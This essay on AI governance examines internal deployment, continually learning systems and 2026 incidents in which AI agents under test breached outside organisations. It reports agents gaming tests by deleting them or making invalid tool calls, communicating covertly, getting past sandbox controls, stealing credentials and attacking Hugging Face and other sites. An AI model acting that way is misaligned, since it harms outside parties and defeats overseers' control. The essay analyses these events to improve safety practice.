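OpenAI relies on isolation during training because, in its view, alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. It also supports strict controls at that stage because the models have not finished their safety training and research sometimes uses larger setups than any customer would, such as 10,000 agents working together on a math problem. When staff start to use the model, the isolation ends, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. But the model has not yet been through the wider pre-release evaluations or outside testing. Internal use can therefore combine broad permissions with less evidence about the model than a customer would get.

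In the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced capabilities for AI research. Safety cases are structured arguments that the risk is acceptable, and the company was already reviewing them before releasing models that had reached its critical capability levels.

A description of current safeguards is weaker than a promise to keep them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for adopting a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when methods go out of date within months. But when a company uses its own model,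 no customer contract limits that use, so the company's framework may be the only written limit.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

METR had already run a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October it examined the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its argument combines several claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

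Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capability, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, partly with the help of the same models.

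They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in monitoring, one of the main safeguards on internal use.

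Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic has since given outsiders access closer to what a demanding customer might want. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. METR's November review of automated research followed a similar high-access assessment, though Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the review.

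Better access will not settle every dispute, because evaluators also need claims they can test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. If a model does well on a company's alignment tests, even an evaluator working inside the company may struggle to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

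## What happens when a system learns while it operates?

METR's reviewers studied Anthropic's models as they stood in mid-July and could assume that each model's weights would not change during the review. Most AI assessments depend on that assumption. It fails for a system that learns while it operates, because doing work for users also changes how the system will behave later.

### The ordinary cycle and the loop

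In the ordinary cycle, a company trains a model, freezes its weights, tests the frozen version and releases it. Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, observes that people almost always use neural networks this way, so a released model never improves from its own experience. To teach its agent about a new programming library, the laboratory has to repeat the cycle. Events at the bank may influence the next version, but only after someone at the laboratory has chosen the data, trained on them and tested the result.

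When a system learns in operation, the version in use acts, its actions produce data, and the data change the next version:

$$D_t \sim P(\theta_t, E_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights of version $t$, and $E_t$ denotes its surroundings, meaning the users, their tasks and whatever else the system deals with. $P$ is the process by which the version generates data, $D_t$, as it works in those surroundings. For the bank's agent, $D_t$ might be one day's code changes, with a record of which ones the programmers kept. $U$ is the training procedure, which takes the current weights and the new data and returns the weights of version $t+1$. In the ordinary cycle, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$ while a version is in service.

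The rule is circular because $\theta_t$ helps determine $D_t$, which determines $\theta_{t+1}$. A quirk in one version of the system can therefore produce data that strengthen that quirk in the next. Training on a fixed dataset avoids this problem because the model's behavior doesn't change the examples.

If the agent had been learning from the bank's programmers, their feedback could have corrected its faulty currency conversions. Each conversion they rejected would have made similar mistakes less likely, and nobody would have needed to file a report. But the same learning could also reinforce the agent's habit of deleting tests, because a programmer who sees only that all the remaining tests pass may well accept the change.

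### Five ways to learn in operation

Systems that learn in operation differ in how much testing comes between an experience and the change it causes, how long the change lasts, and how many people it affects. By those measures, scheduled retraining merges development and operation the least. Every month or quarter, a company retrains the model on recent data, tests the result and replaces the old version. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of changing a trained model, partly by how long the change lasts, and counts scheduled retraining as a permanent change. It adds that retraining gradually becomes continual learning as the updates get smaller and more frequent.

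According to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, most other providers of large language models train on static datasets or pay people to label examples, and give users a new model only in a named release every few months. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes an invented but ordinary case in which a retailer regularly retrains its recruitment screening system on the last twelve months of applications. Data from operation enter development, but the retailer has time to check whether the new version treats some groups of applicants worse.

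A system can also learn with fixed weights $\theta$ if it stores notes from earlier tasks and reads them later. Its stored memory $m_t$ then changes with use. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind research system that searches for better algorithms. AlphaEvolve stores past attempts and uses them to write new prompts for a frozen model.

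Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, think that much of what people want from a learning assistant belongs outside the weights. An assistant should remember a user's preferences and reflect policy changes while keeping the abilities that someone has already validated. Engineers can inspect a stored document and track its versions, which is much harder with a fact spread across billions of weights. However, Abbas and colleagues warn that an outdated or poisoned document can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

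Memory can also change behaviour that matters for safety. Suppose the bank's agent stores the note "changes of fewer than ten lines go through faster", which is true because the bank's managers have exempted small changes from review. If the agent follows the note, it will split its work into small changes, most of which no person will read. The laboratory's tests would still be accurate for the weights alone, but they would not cover the combination of weights and stored note that the bank is now running.

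Yuksekgonul and colleagues go further and train the weights while the model is working on a problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, is a research prototype. It starts from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and gives it a single hard problem, such as making a small program for a graphics chip run faster. The model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights before the next 512. After 50 such steps the researchers keep the best solution. Each step has the form

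$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \eta \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_i),$$

where $i$ counts the steps, $J$ measures how good the model's attempts are, $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Standard reinforcement learning would use the average reward as $J$. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give far more weight to the best attempts, since they need only one excellent solution. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the winning program took 2,198 microseconds, against 4,531 for the best human entry.

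Development and operation are almost the same activity here, and the researchers note that there is "no separate deployment phase". The risk is still fairly easy to contain, because the product is code that experts can check before anyone uses it. But the trained model may perform poorly on average and be unsuited to any other task, so the published model's safety tests would be weak evidence about it. A run costs about $500, so an operator can now briefly become a developer at very little expense.

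Some commercial products already use frequent reinforcement learning from live users. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. According to a summary by Plushcap (2025), releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher.

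The reward teaches the model when to stay silent. Cursor wanted suggestions only when the user had at least a 25% chance of accepting. One way to achieve this would be to award 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, subtract 0.25 for a rejected one and give nothing for silence. If $p$ is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is then

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

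which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%.

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs automated tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

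Jackson and colleagues want to train in sessions with real users because simulated users are hard to build. A company can copy a programmer's computer quite accurately, but a model of the programmer introduces errors. This is a good argument for the method, which thoroughly merges development and operation. The same session does a customer's work and trains the next version, and any mistakes the system makes are in the customer's code.

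The most extreme cases are systems that change their own weights or structure, and the clearest examples are still research prototypes. In Xie's SoftModel, every weight stays trainable for the model's whole life, and the network can also add units, layers and inputs. A general language model controls when to teach the network and when to let it grow. The part that learns is tiny, and its knowledge of one subject takes up only kilobytes.

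In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write new facts into models of up to 27 billion weights after release. The researchers chose the facts and ran the training themselves, although the paper's subtitle refers to language models that update their own weights. They describe a model that keeps improving itself only as a future possibility. Anthropic's use of a model to generate training data is a slower version of this, since the changes affect a successor and not the model itself.

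Most large models still do not learn this way. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call the current generation "largely static". They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns new tasks gets worse at old ones. Composer shows that companies can work around the problem in at least one commercially important area.

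### Test results for a version no longer running

Suppose that a full assessment of the bank's agent takes 14 days and that the agent updates every night. The assessors start on version 1 on the morning of day 1 and finish on the evening of day 14. By then, versions 1 to 14 have each been in service for a day without a completed assessment. Versions 2 to 14 will never get one, and version 1 has been out of service for 13 days. When the bank's managers read the report on day 15, their programmers are using version 15.

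If the assessors began a new assessment as soon as they finished the last one, they would assess 26 versions in a year and miss 339. In general, if an assessment takes time $A$ and the system updates every $u$, the running version is about $A/u$ updates ahead of the tested one when the report arrives.

| Interval between updates | Updates by the end of a 14-day assessment |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Usually none |
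| 1 day | 14 |
| 5 hours, as with Composer at its fastest | 67 |
| 2 hours, as with Tab | 168 |

Cursor runs automated tests on each version of Composer before releasing it. These tests can detect a sudden loss of coding skill within a few hours. They are less suited to questions that take people and time to answer, such as whether a determined expert can trick the agent into leaking a password, or whether programmers have started to trust it too much.

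It is often reasonable to keep relying on a report after a single small update, but small changes can add up, so a report on version 1 may not apply to version 15. Suppose version 1 deletes a test in 0.10% of its tasks, and the nightly check compares each version with the previous one and accepts any increase of up to 0.02 percentage points. Every update could pass, and version 15 could still delete tests in 0.38% of its tasks, almost four times as often as version 1.

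Updates can also affect abilities they weren't meant to change. Liu and colleagues wrote sets of facts into a model one after another and tracked its scores on four general tests. Three of the scores ended 3.0 to 4.7 points lower. The fourth, on a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points, and more than half of that drop came after the first set. In a separate series, the model's recall of the first set dropped to 19.3% after five later updates. Replaying some of the old material during each update kept recall at 84.8%.

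A company also can't rely on the training run to reveal such problems. When Liu and colleagues taught a model about a Python library it already partly knew, the training error fell normally but the model gained very little. They conclude that successful optimisation is not evidence that the model has learned what they intended.

Goemans and colleagues warn that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour. A malicious user might cause this with poisoned data, or the model might accidentally lose its safety training while learning something else. A company that assesses models only before release would miss both. They suggest monitoring after release, but add that much depends on how companies implement continual learning.

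### Users who know the old version

People who work with a system learn where it tends to make mistakes. After three months, a programmer at the bank might know that the agent handles dates reliably but often gets currencies wrong, and check its work accordingly. If an update reverses this, the programmer will still check the currencies closely and skim the dates, where the agent now makes more mistakes.

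In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) study a version of this problem in which even an expert user cannot explain why a system now gives a different answer to the same question. They say this can happen when nobody recorded the change, when the record is in a technical document that the user never sees, or when the user has the right document but no time to read it, like a doctor in an emergency.

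More disclosure is only a partial remedy. If a bank received a notice every night, its programmers would probably stop reading them within a week. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that users hear about a change only if it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. Different people would get different notices, although a change in how often the agent deletes tests might be reported to both the programmers and the managers, and a change in its speed to neither.

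The proposal sensibly allows for limited attention, but someone has to know in advance which changes matter. The laboratory might set no threshold for deleted tests because it still assumed that a person read every change. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their framework with a medical example, so we don't yet know how well such thresholds would work in a busy hospital or bank.

Copies of the same system can also come to behave differently if they learn from different users. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If the laboratory did this with its agent, the bank would have its own version, and its managers could infer less than before from another bank's good experience.

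### Data that the system helped to make

A recital about bias in the AI Act addresses one form of this problem. It singles out feedback loops, in which a system's outputs "influence inputs for future operations" (AI Act Explorer). The retailer's recruitment system could create one, because the retailer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and it mostly hires people the system ranked highly. If the system wrongly gives low ranks to applicants with career gaps, later data will include few such people whose performance could reveal the mistake.

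With reinforcement learning, the system's behaviour also determines which data count as failures. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a bad score on a task it was likely to fail by deliberately making an invalid request, and training pushed it towards doing so. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

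Another case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It began to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but nothing in the reward limited how many the agent asked. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. They write that the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

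They argue that such reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a better score. Real users have work to finish and will complain, so every attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice. But when the agent deletes a test, the bank's programmer sees a clean result and is pleased with it. Customers whom the bank has charged twice complain weeks later, and the training data do not include their complaints.

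Attacks through training data can also take effect sooner when a system learns while it operates. Poisoned public code may take months to affect a released model. If the agent learns from its users every five hours, an attacker with enough accounts could accept insecure suggestions all morning and might affect other customers by the evening. The laboratory can defend against this by limiting how much any group of accounts can influence an update. But it will still have to consider that any user might contribute training data as well as misuse the running system.

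### Approving changes in advance

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified counts as a new system and must undergo a new conformity assessment. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example. If this rule covered everything a system learned, a recruitment tool that updated daily would need a new assessment every day.

The Act's exception for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance therefore also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The European Commission's *Article 43* also requires the technical documentation to describe these changes. CERRE infers that the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, since changes beyond those limits could bring new risks.

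In effect, the provider assesses a set of possible versions in place of a single one. If $K$ is the set that the plan allows, learning remains within the plan as long as

$$\theta_t \in K \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This limits how the system can change, but development and operation are still not separate. The system still learns from the people it affects, and they still use versions that nobody has fully assessed. How much protection they get depends on how narrow $K$ is and on whether anyone checks that the current version is inside it. For example, "The system will adapt to new data" rules out almost nothing, while "The error rate stays below 5% for every group of applicants" is a useful limit if the provider measures the error rate after each update.

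Providers also have a reason to define $K$ broadly. CERRE points out that the scope of the first assessment is a strategic choice, because it determines who will have to reassess the system later. With a broad plan, the provider avoids new assessments, but the customer knows less precisely what it has bought.

A planned change to one system can also make another less reliable. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The supplier of A retrains it on newer patients under a plan it declared in advance. A's estimates for elderly patients improve, and the update probably does not count as a substantial modification. But the hospital's supplier tested C with the old estimates, so C's alarms may become less reliable even though C itself has not changed.

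CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require periodic checks on whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. In the example of the deleted tests, this would mean comparing version 15 with version 1 as well as with version 14. CERRE wants regulators to weigh the extra burden, and it generally favours leaving routine updates outside the rule. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. For a system that updates daily, the burden of checking looks small compared with the drift it could reveal, since one comparison a month would cover about thirty updates.

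Companies often compare versions of a live system by giving randomly chosen users the new one, as Cursor did with Composer. CERRE explains that if the system is high-risk, the comparison might count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could require a new assessment.

These rules would probably not help the bank, because its agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. General-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment, so they have no approved baseline against which to measure a change. As of June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the AI Office's guidelines on substantial modification. Even for medical devices, where regulators have long experience of approving changes, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the Act's rules fit with existing device law when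 a device keeps learning.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a similar idea called a predetermined change control plan. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the manufacturer specifies which changes it expects to make to the model and which methods and controls will keep the device safe and effective while it makes them. The manufacturer also has to monitor how the device performs in real use. A plan for the bank's agent might allow weekly retraining on the bank's own code, with an evaluation on 2,000 fixed tasks after each update. The bank would restore the previous version if the agent deleted a test in more than two of those tasks.

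A plan like this could nearly restore the separation if each version had to pass a demanding test before anyone used it. With a weaker test, the plan only limits the change. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how demanding the test is. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency, with manufacturers omitting technical details needed to judge a model's reliability.

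The AI Act also requires monitoring after release, which the European Commission's text of the definitions describes as providers collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for immediate correction. Monitoring does not restore the separation between development and operation, because it starts after people already rely on the version in question. It can shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed, provided the company keeps old versions and records which one produced each output. Otherwise, a bank that discovered a faulty payment from last Tuesday might be unable to examine the version of the agent that wrote the code.

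### A copy that learns and a copy that serves

A company can also keep two copies of a system, one that learns and one that does the work. In SoftModel, all training takes place in a working copy, while users deal only with a committed version. The working copy replaces the committed version only if it does better on recent examples that Xie keeps out of all training. If $w_t$ is the working copy, $c_t$ the committed version and $G$ the score on those examples, then

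$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, D_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} w_{t+1} & \text{if } G(w_{t+1}) > G(c_t), \\ c_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This restores the separation for whatever $G$ measures. The working copy can go wrong without affecting anyone, and test results apply to the version people are using. Composer's five-hour cycle follows the same pattern with a quicker test. To get the full benefit, the laboratory would let its working copy learn every night and keep the bank's version unchanged until a 14-day assessment was complete. The bank could receive a new version every two weeks with one team of assessors, or every day with fourteen teams, though each version would be two weeks old when it arrived.

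Such a delay makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, because the data come from an older version than the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues want the two versions to be the same, or very nearly. If the bank uses a version from two weeks ago, all of its programmers' decisions concern that version. A company that values fast learning therefore has an engineering reason to keep its tests short.

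A single score is also too crude for safety decisions. An agent that repairs more bugs but also deletes more tests might well score higher overall. The laboratory would do better to require that useful work improve and that none of several safety measures get worse. The examples used for those measures would have to come from outside the loop, because a test set drawn from changes the bank's programmers accepted would include the test deletions they overlooked.

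SoftModel is weak evidence that the design would work for a frontier model. It is a small system by one researcher, who reports that several predictions about the value of growth failed. Xie also claims protection only against a careless operator, not a hostile one. But the idea of testing a copy before putting it into use does not depend on the rest of the system, and any company that can store two sets of weights could adopt it.

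Liu and colleagues describe a way to return a model to its tested version after further training. To save memory, many released models store each weight as one of sixteen values, and the software rounds everything in between. Their method, in-cell learning, changes each weight only within the range that rounds to its stored value. Suppose the stored value is 0.50 and everything from 0.45 to 0.55 rounds to it. Training may move the weight that the model uses to 0.53, but rounding still returns 0.50. A separate file holds the change, so an operator can remove it and recover the released model exactly. On several published models, Liu and colleagues stored between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts in this way.

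Each set of facts uses up some of the limited space. When the space runs short, the company has to round the weights again, which produces a new released model. Liu and colleagues treat this model as a major version that the company must declare and measure. Across five such events, rounding again lowered the average score on general tests by about 0.8 points.

The updated model behaves differently from the released one even though both round to the same file, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the released model's test results apply to the updated one. Their method limits how far each weight can move and makes the update reversible, but it does not change the separation between development and operation. If the bank's agent deleted a test after such an update, the laboratory could restore the assessed version within minutes, but it could not recall payments that had already gone out.

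## Can training and testing in a sandbox harm the outside world?

When a laboratory lets one copy of its agent learn in a sandbox and gives the bank only tested versions, it seems that the laboratory's mistakes can't hurt anyone. If so, an analyst could treat the developers as the only actors in development.

Companies and legislators have both relied on this assumption. OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to discuss in research publications, in a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers to report certain grave events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. (Red-teaming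 means staging attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.) The sponsors cited a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, but that break-in happened during a structured test.

### From a training run to another company's servers

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training runs that began in May, for research models the company never intended to release. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal service with a limited connection. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent searched at length for a way past the block but did not find one. Over the next few weeks, agents in separate runs began leaving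 each other messages, which nobody had planned for, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

Agents in research runs had already used outsiders' accounts weeks before the evaluation that made the news. On 13 May, an agent in an experiment that permitted web access used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed login token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July break-in.

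OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked out the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and tightened its controls, but the leaders handling the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

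The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve secret data. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. On 8 July agents got around the new controls and back onto the internet, where they looked for help in passing the test. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have useful material, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems without having been told to.

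METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the earlier training runs, so the account of what happened in May comes only from OpenAI.

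Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered it. The next day OpenAI, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and learned from Hugging Face that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July.

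### The people outside

Hugging Face suffered the most. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online and used it as a base, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised. They stored files in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. In the July updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts, each on a different service, including two that the agents had only read.

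OpenAI was also a victim. The agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

A wider review then found more cases, and by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*. Some agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and OpenAI was removing user images from hosting sites. A sandbox that leaks data can therefore harm people whose data the laboratory holds, even if the agent never attacks anything of theirs.

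Some of the harm was minor but affected people who had no security team. Agents used a German wiki to leave each other messages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes ten more sites that Reuters identified, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. OpenAI calls this "agent spam". Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, so its list of affected parties is best read as a minimum.

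### Fewer safeguards than the product

The agents in the July evaluation ran with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI's customers use. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had switched off the classifiers that stop people from using them for serious hacking and had made the models less likely to refuse. The agents also lacked the product's usual instructions and its automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations either.

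This is a reasonable way to measure ability, since a filter that blocked every attempt would hide what the model could do without it. But it leaves the sandbox as the main thing protecting outsiders from a model that may be more capable than any on sale. A test can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders than the finished product. OpenAI later found that its product's setup greatly reduces this kind of behaviour.

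OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the on-call staff had received one on 27 June.

OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. This requirement covers any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a smaller part in the break-in. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. To reduce the agents' incentive to cheat, it is expanding training that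 rewards them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. 日本時事新聞 reports that a job in the new offline training environment stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the break-ins.

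Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

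In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so in four runs it attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

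The security company was harmed because it was doing its job. Nobody had chosen it as a target, even by mistake, and an analyst who had tried to list the possible victims before the test would probably have missed it.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so such incidents are rare but not negligible for a company that tests on this scale. The count also depends on how the transcripts are searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the July review had missed because it relied on an AI agent to search and overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

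In the fourth incident, according to ITPro, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and the model went on to attack an outside machine until its budget ran out. OpenAI's agents had also been stuck on tasks they could not finish. Checking that a task is possible and that the agent can give up therefore protects outsiders as well as improving the test.

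Like OpenAI, Anthropic had run its tests without the classifiers and monitoring that come with its released models, although the tested models kept their safety training. It says the missing safeguards would have blocked the attacks. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and plans continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors. It concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system its models run in.

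### A boundary defeated and a boundary never in place

OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct access to the internet, but the agents got past it by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic's machines were connected to the internet from the start. In Singh and colleagues' notation for sandboxes, OpenAI underestimated *R*, the risk that gets past the boundary, while Anthropic was wrong about *B*, the boundary itself.

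The difference matters for prevention. If someone at Anthropic or Irregular had tried to load an outside web page from a test machine, they would probably have found the problem in minutes. The same check would have falsely reassured OpenAI, which needed someone to attack the boundary as persistently as its agents would, and people to act on the warnings from inside.

Responsibility was also divided differently in the two cases. OpenAI built its own sandbox, although part of it ran on software from another company, JFrog, which then had to repair the flaws. In Anthropic's case, information about whether the models had internet access had to pass between two organisations. This is the same problem as the laboratory's unwritten assumption that a person would read every change, except that both parties here were on the development side. Anthropic wrote "no internet access" into its prompt although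 nobody had confirmed this, and the models then used the statement as a reason to treat real companies as simulated.

To the company whose database the model opened, however, it makes no difference whether someone broke a boundary or forgot to build one.

### Redrawing the list of actors

Suppose the laboratory hires a vendor to test whether its agent can break into a fictional bank, and the vendor happens to give the bank a real bank's name. If the agent gets out of the sandbox, it could end up in the payment system of a bank that never bought it. The table lists the actors an analyst should consider for such a test, with their counterparts in 2026.

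| Actor | Counterpart in 2026 | What it knows about the test | What it can change | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's testers | Evaluation staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | The tasks and the intended boundary, but perhaps not the real one | Whether to start, monitor or stop the run | Time, and the laboratory's reputation |
| Laboratory's security staff | OpenAI's on-call responders | Alerts, perhaps without knowing what they mean | Whether to escalate, and sometimes whether to stop the run | Control of the laboratory's own systems |
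| Evaluation vendor | Irregular | How it built the environment | Connections and the choice of fictional targets | Contracts and reputation |
| Supplier of software in the sandbox | JFrog | Its product, but not its unknown flaws | The flaws, once someone reports them | Customers' trust |
| Outside firms | Hugging Face; the security company that scans packages | Nothing, until they notice an intruder | Their own defences | Data, credentials and the cost of repairs |
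| Those firms' users | Owners of exposed credentials; Modal's customer | Nothing | Their own passwords and settings | Control of their accounts |
| Members of the public | The wiki's administrator; the chemistry teacher | At most, that strange messages have appeared | Their own pages | Time |
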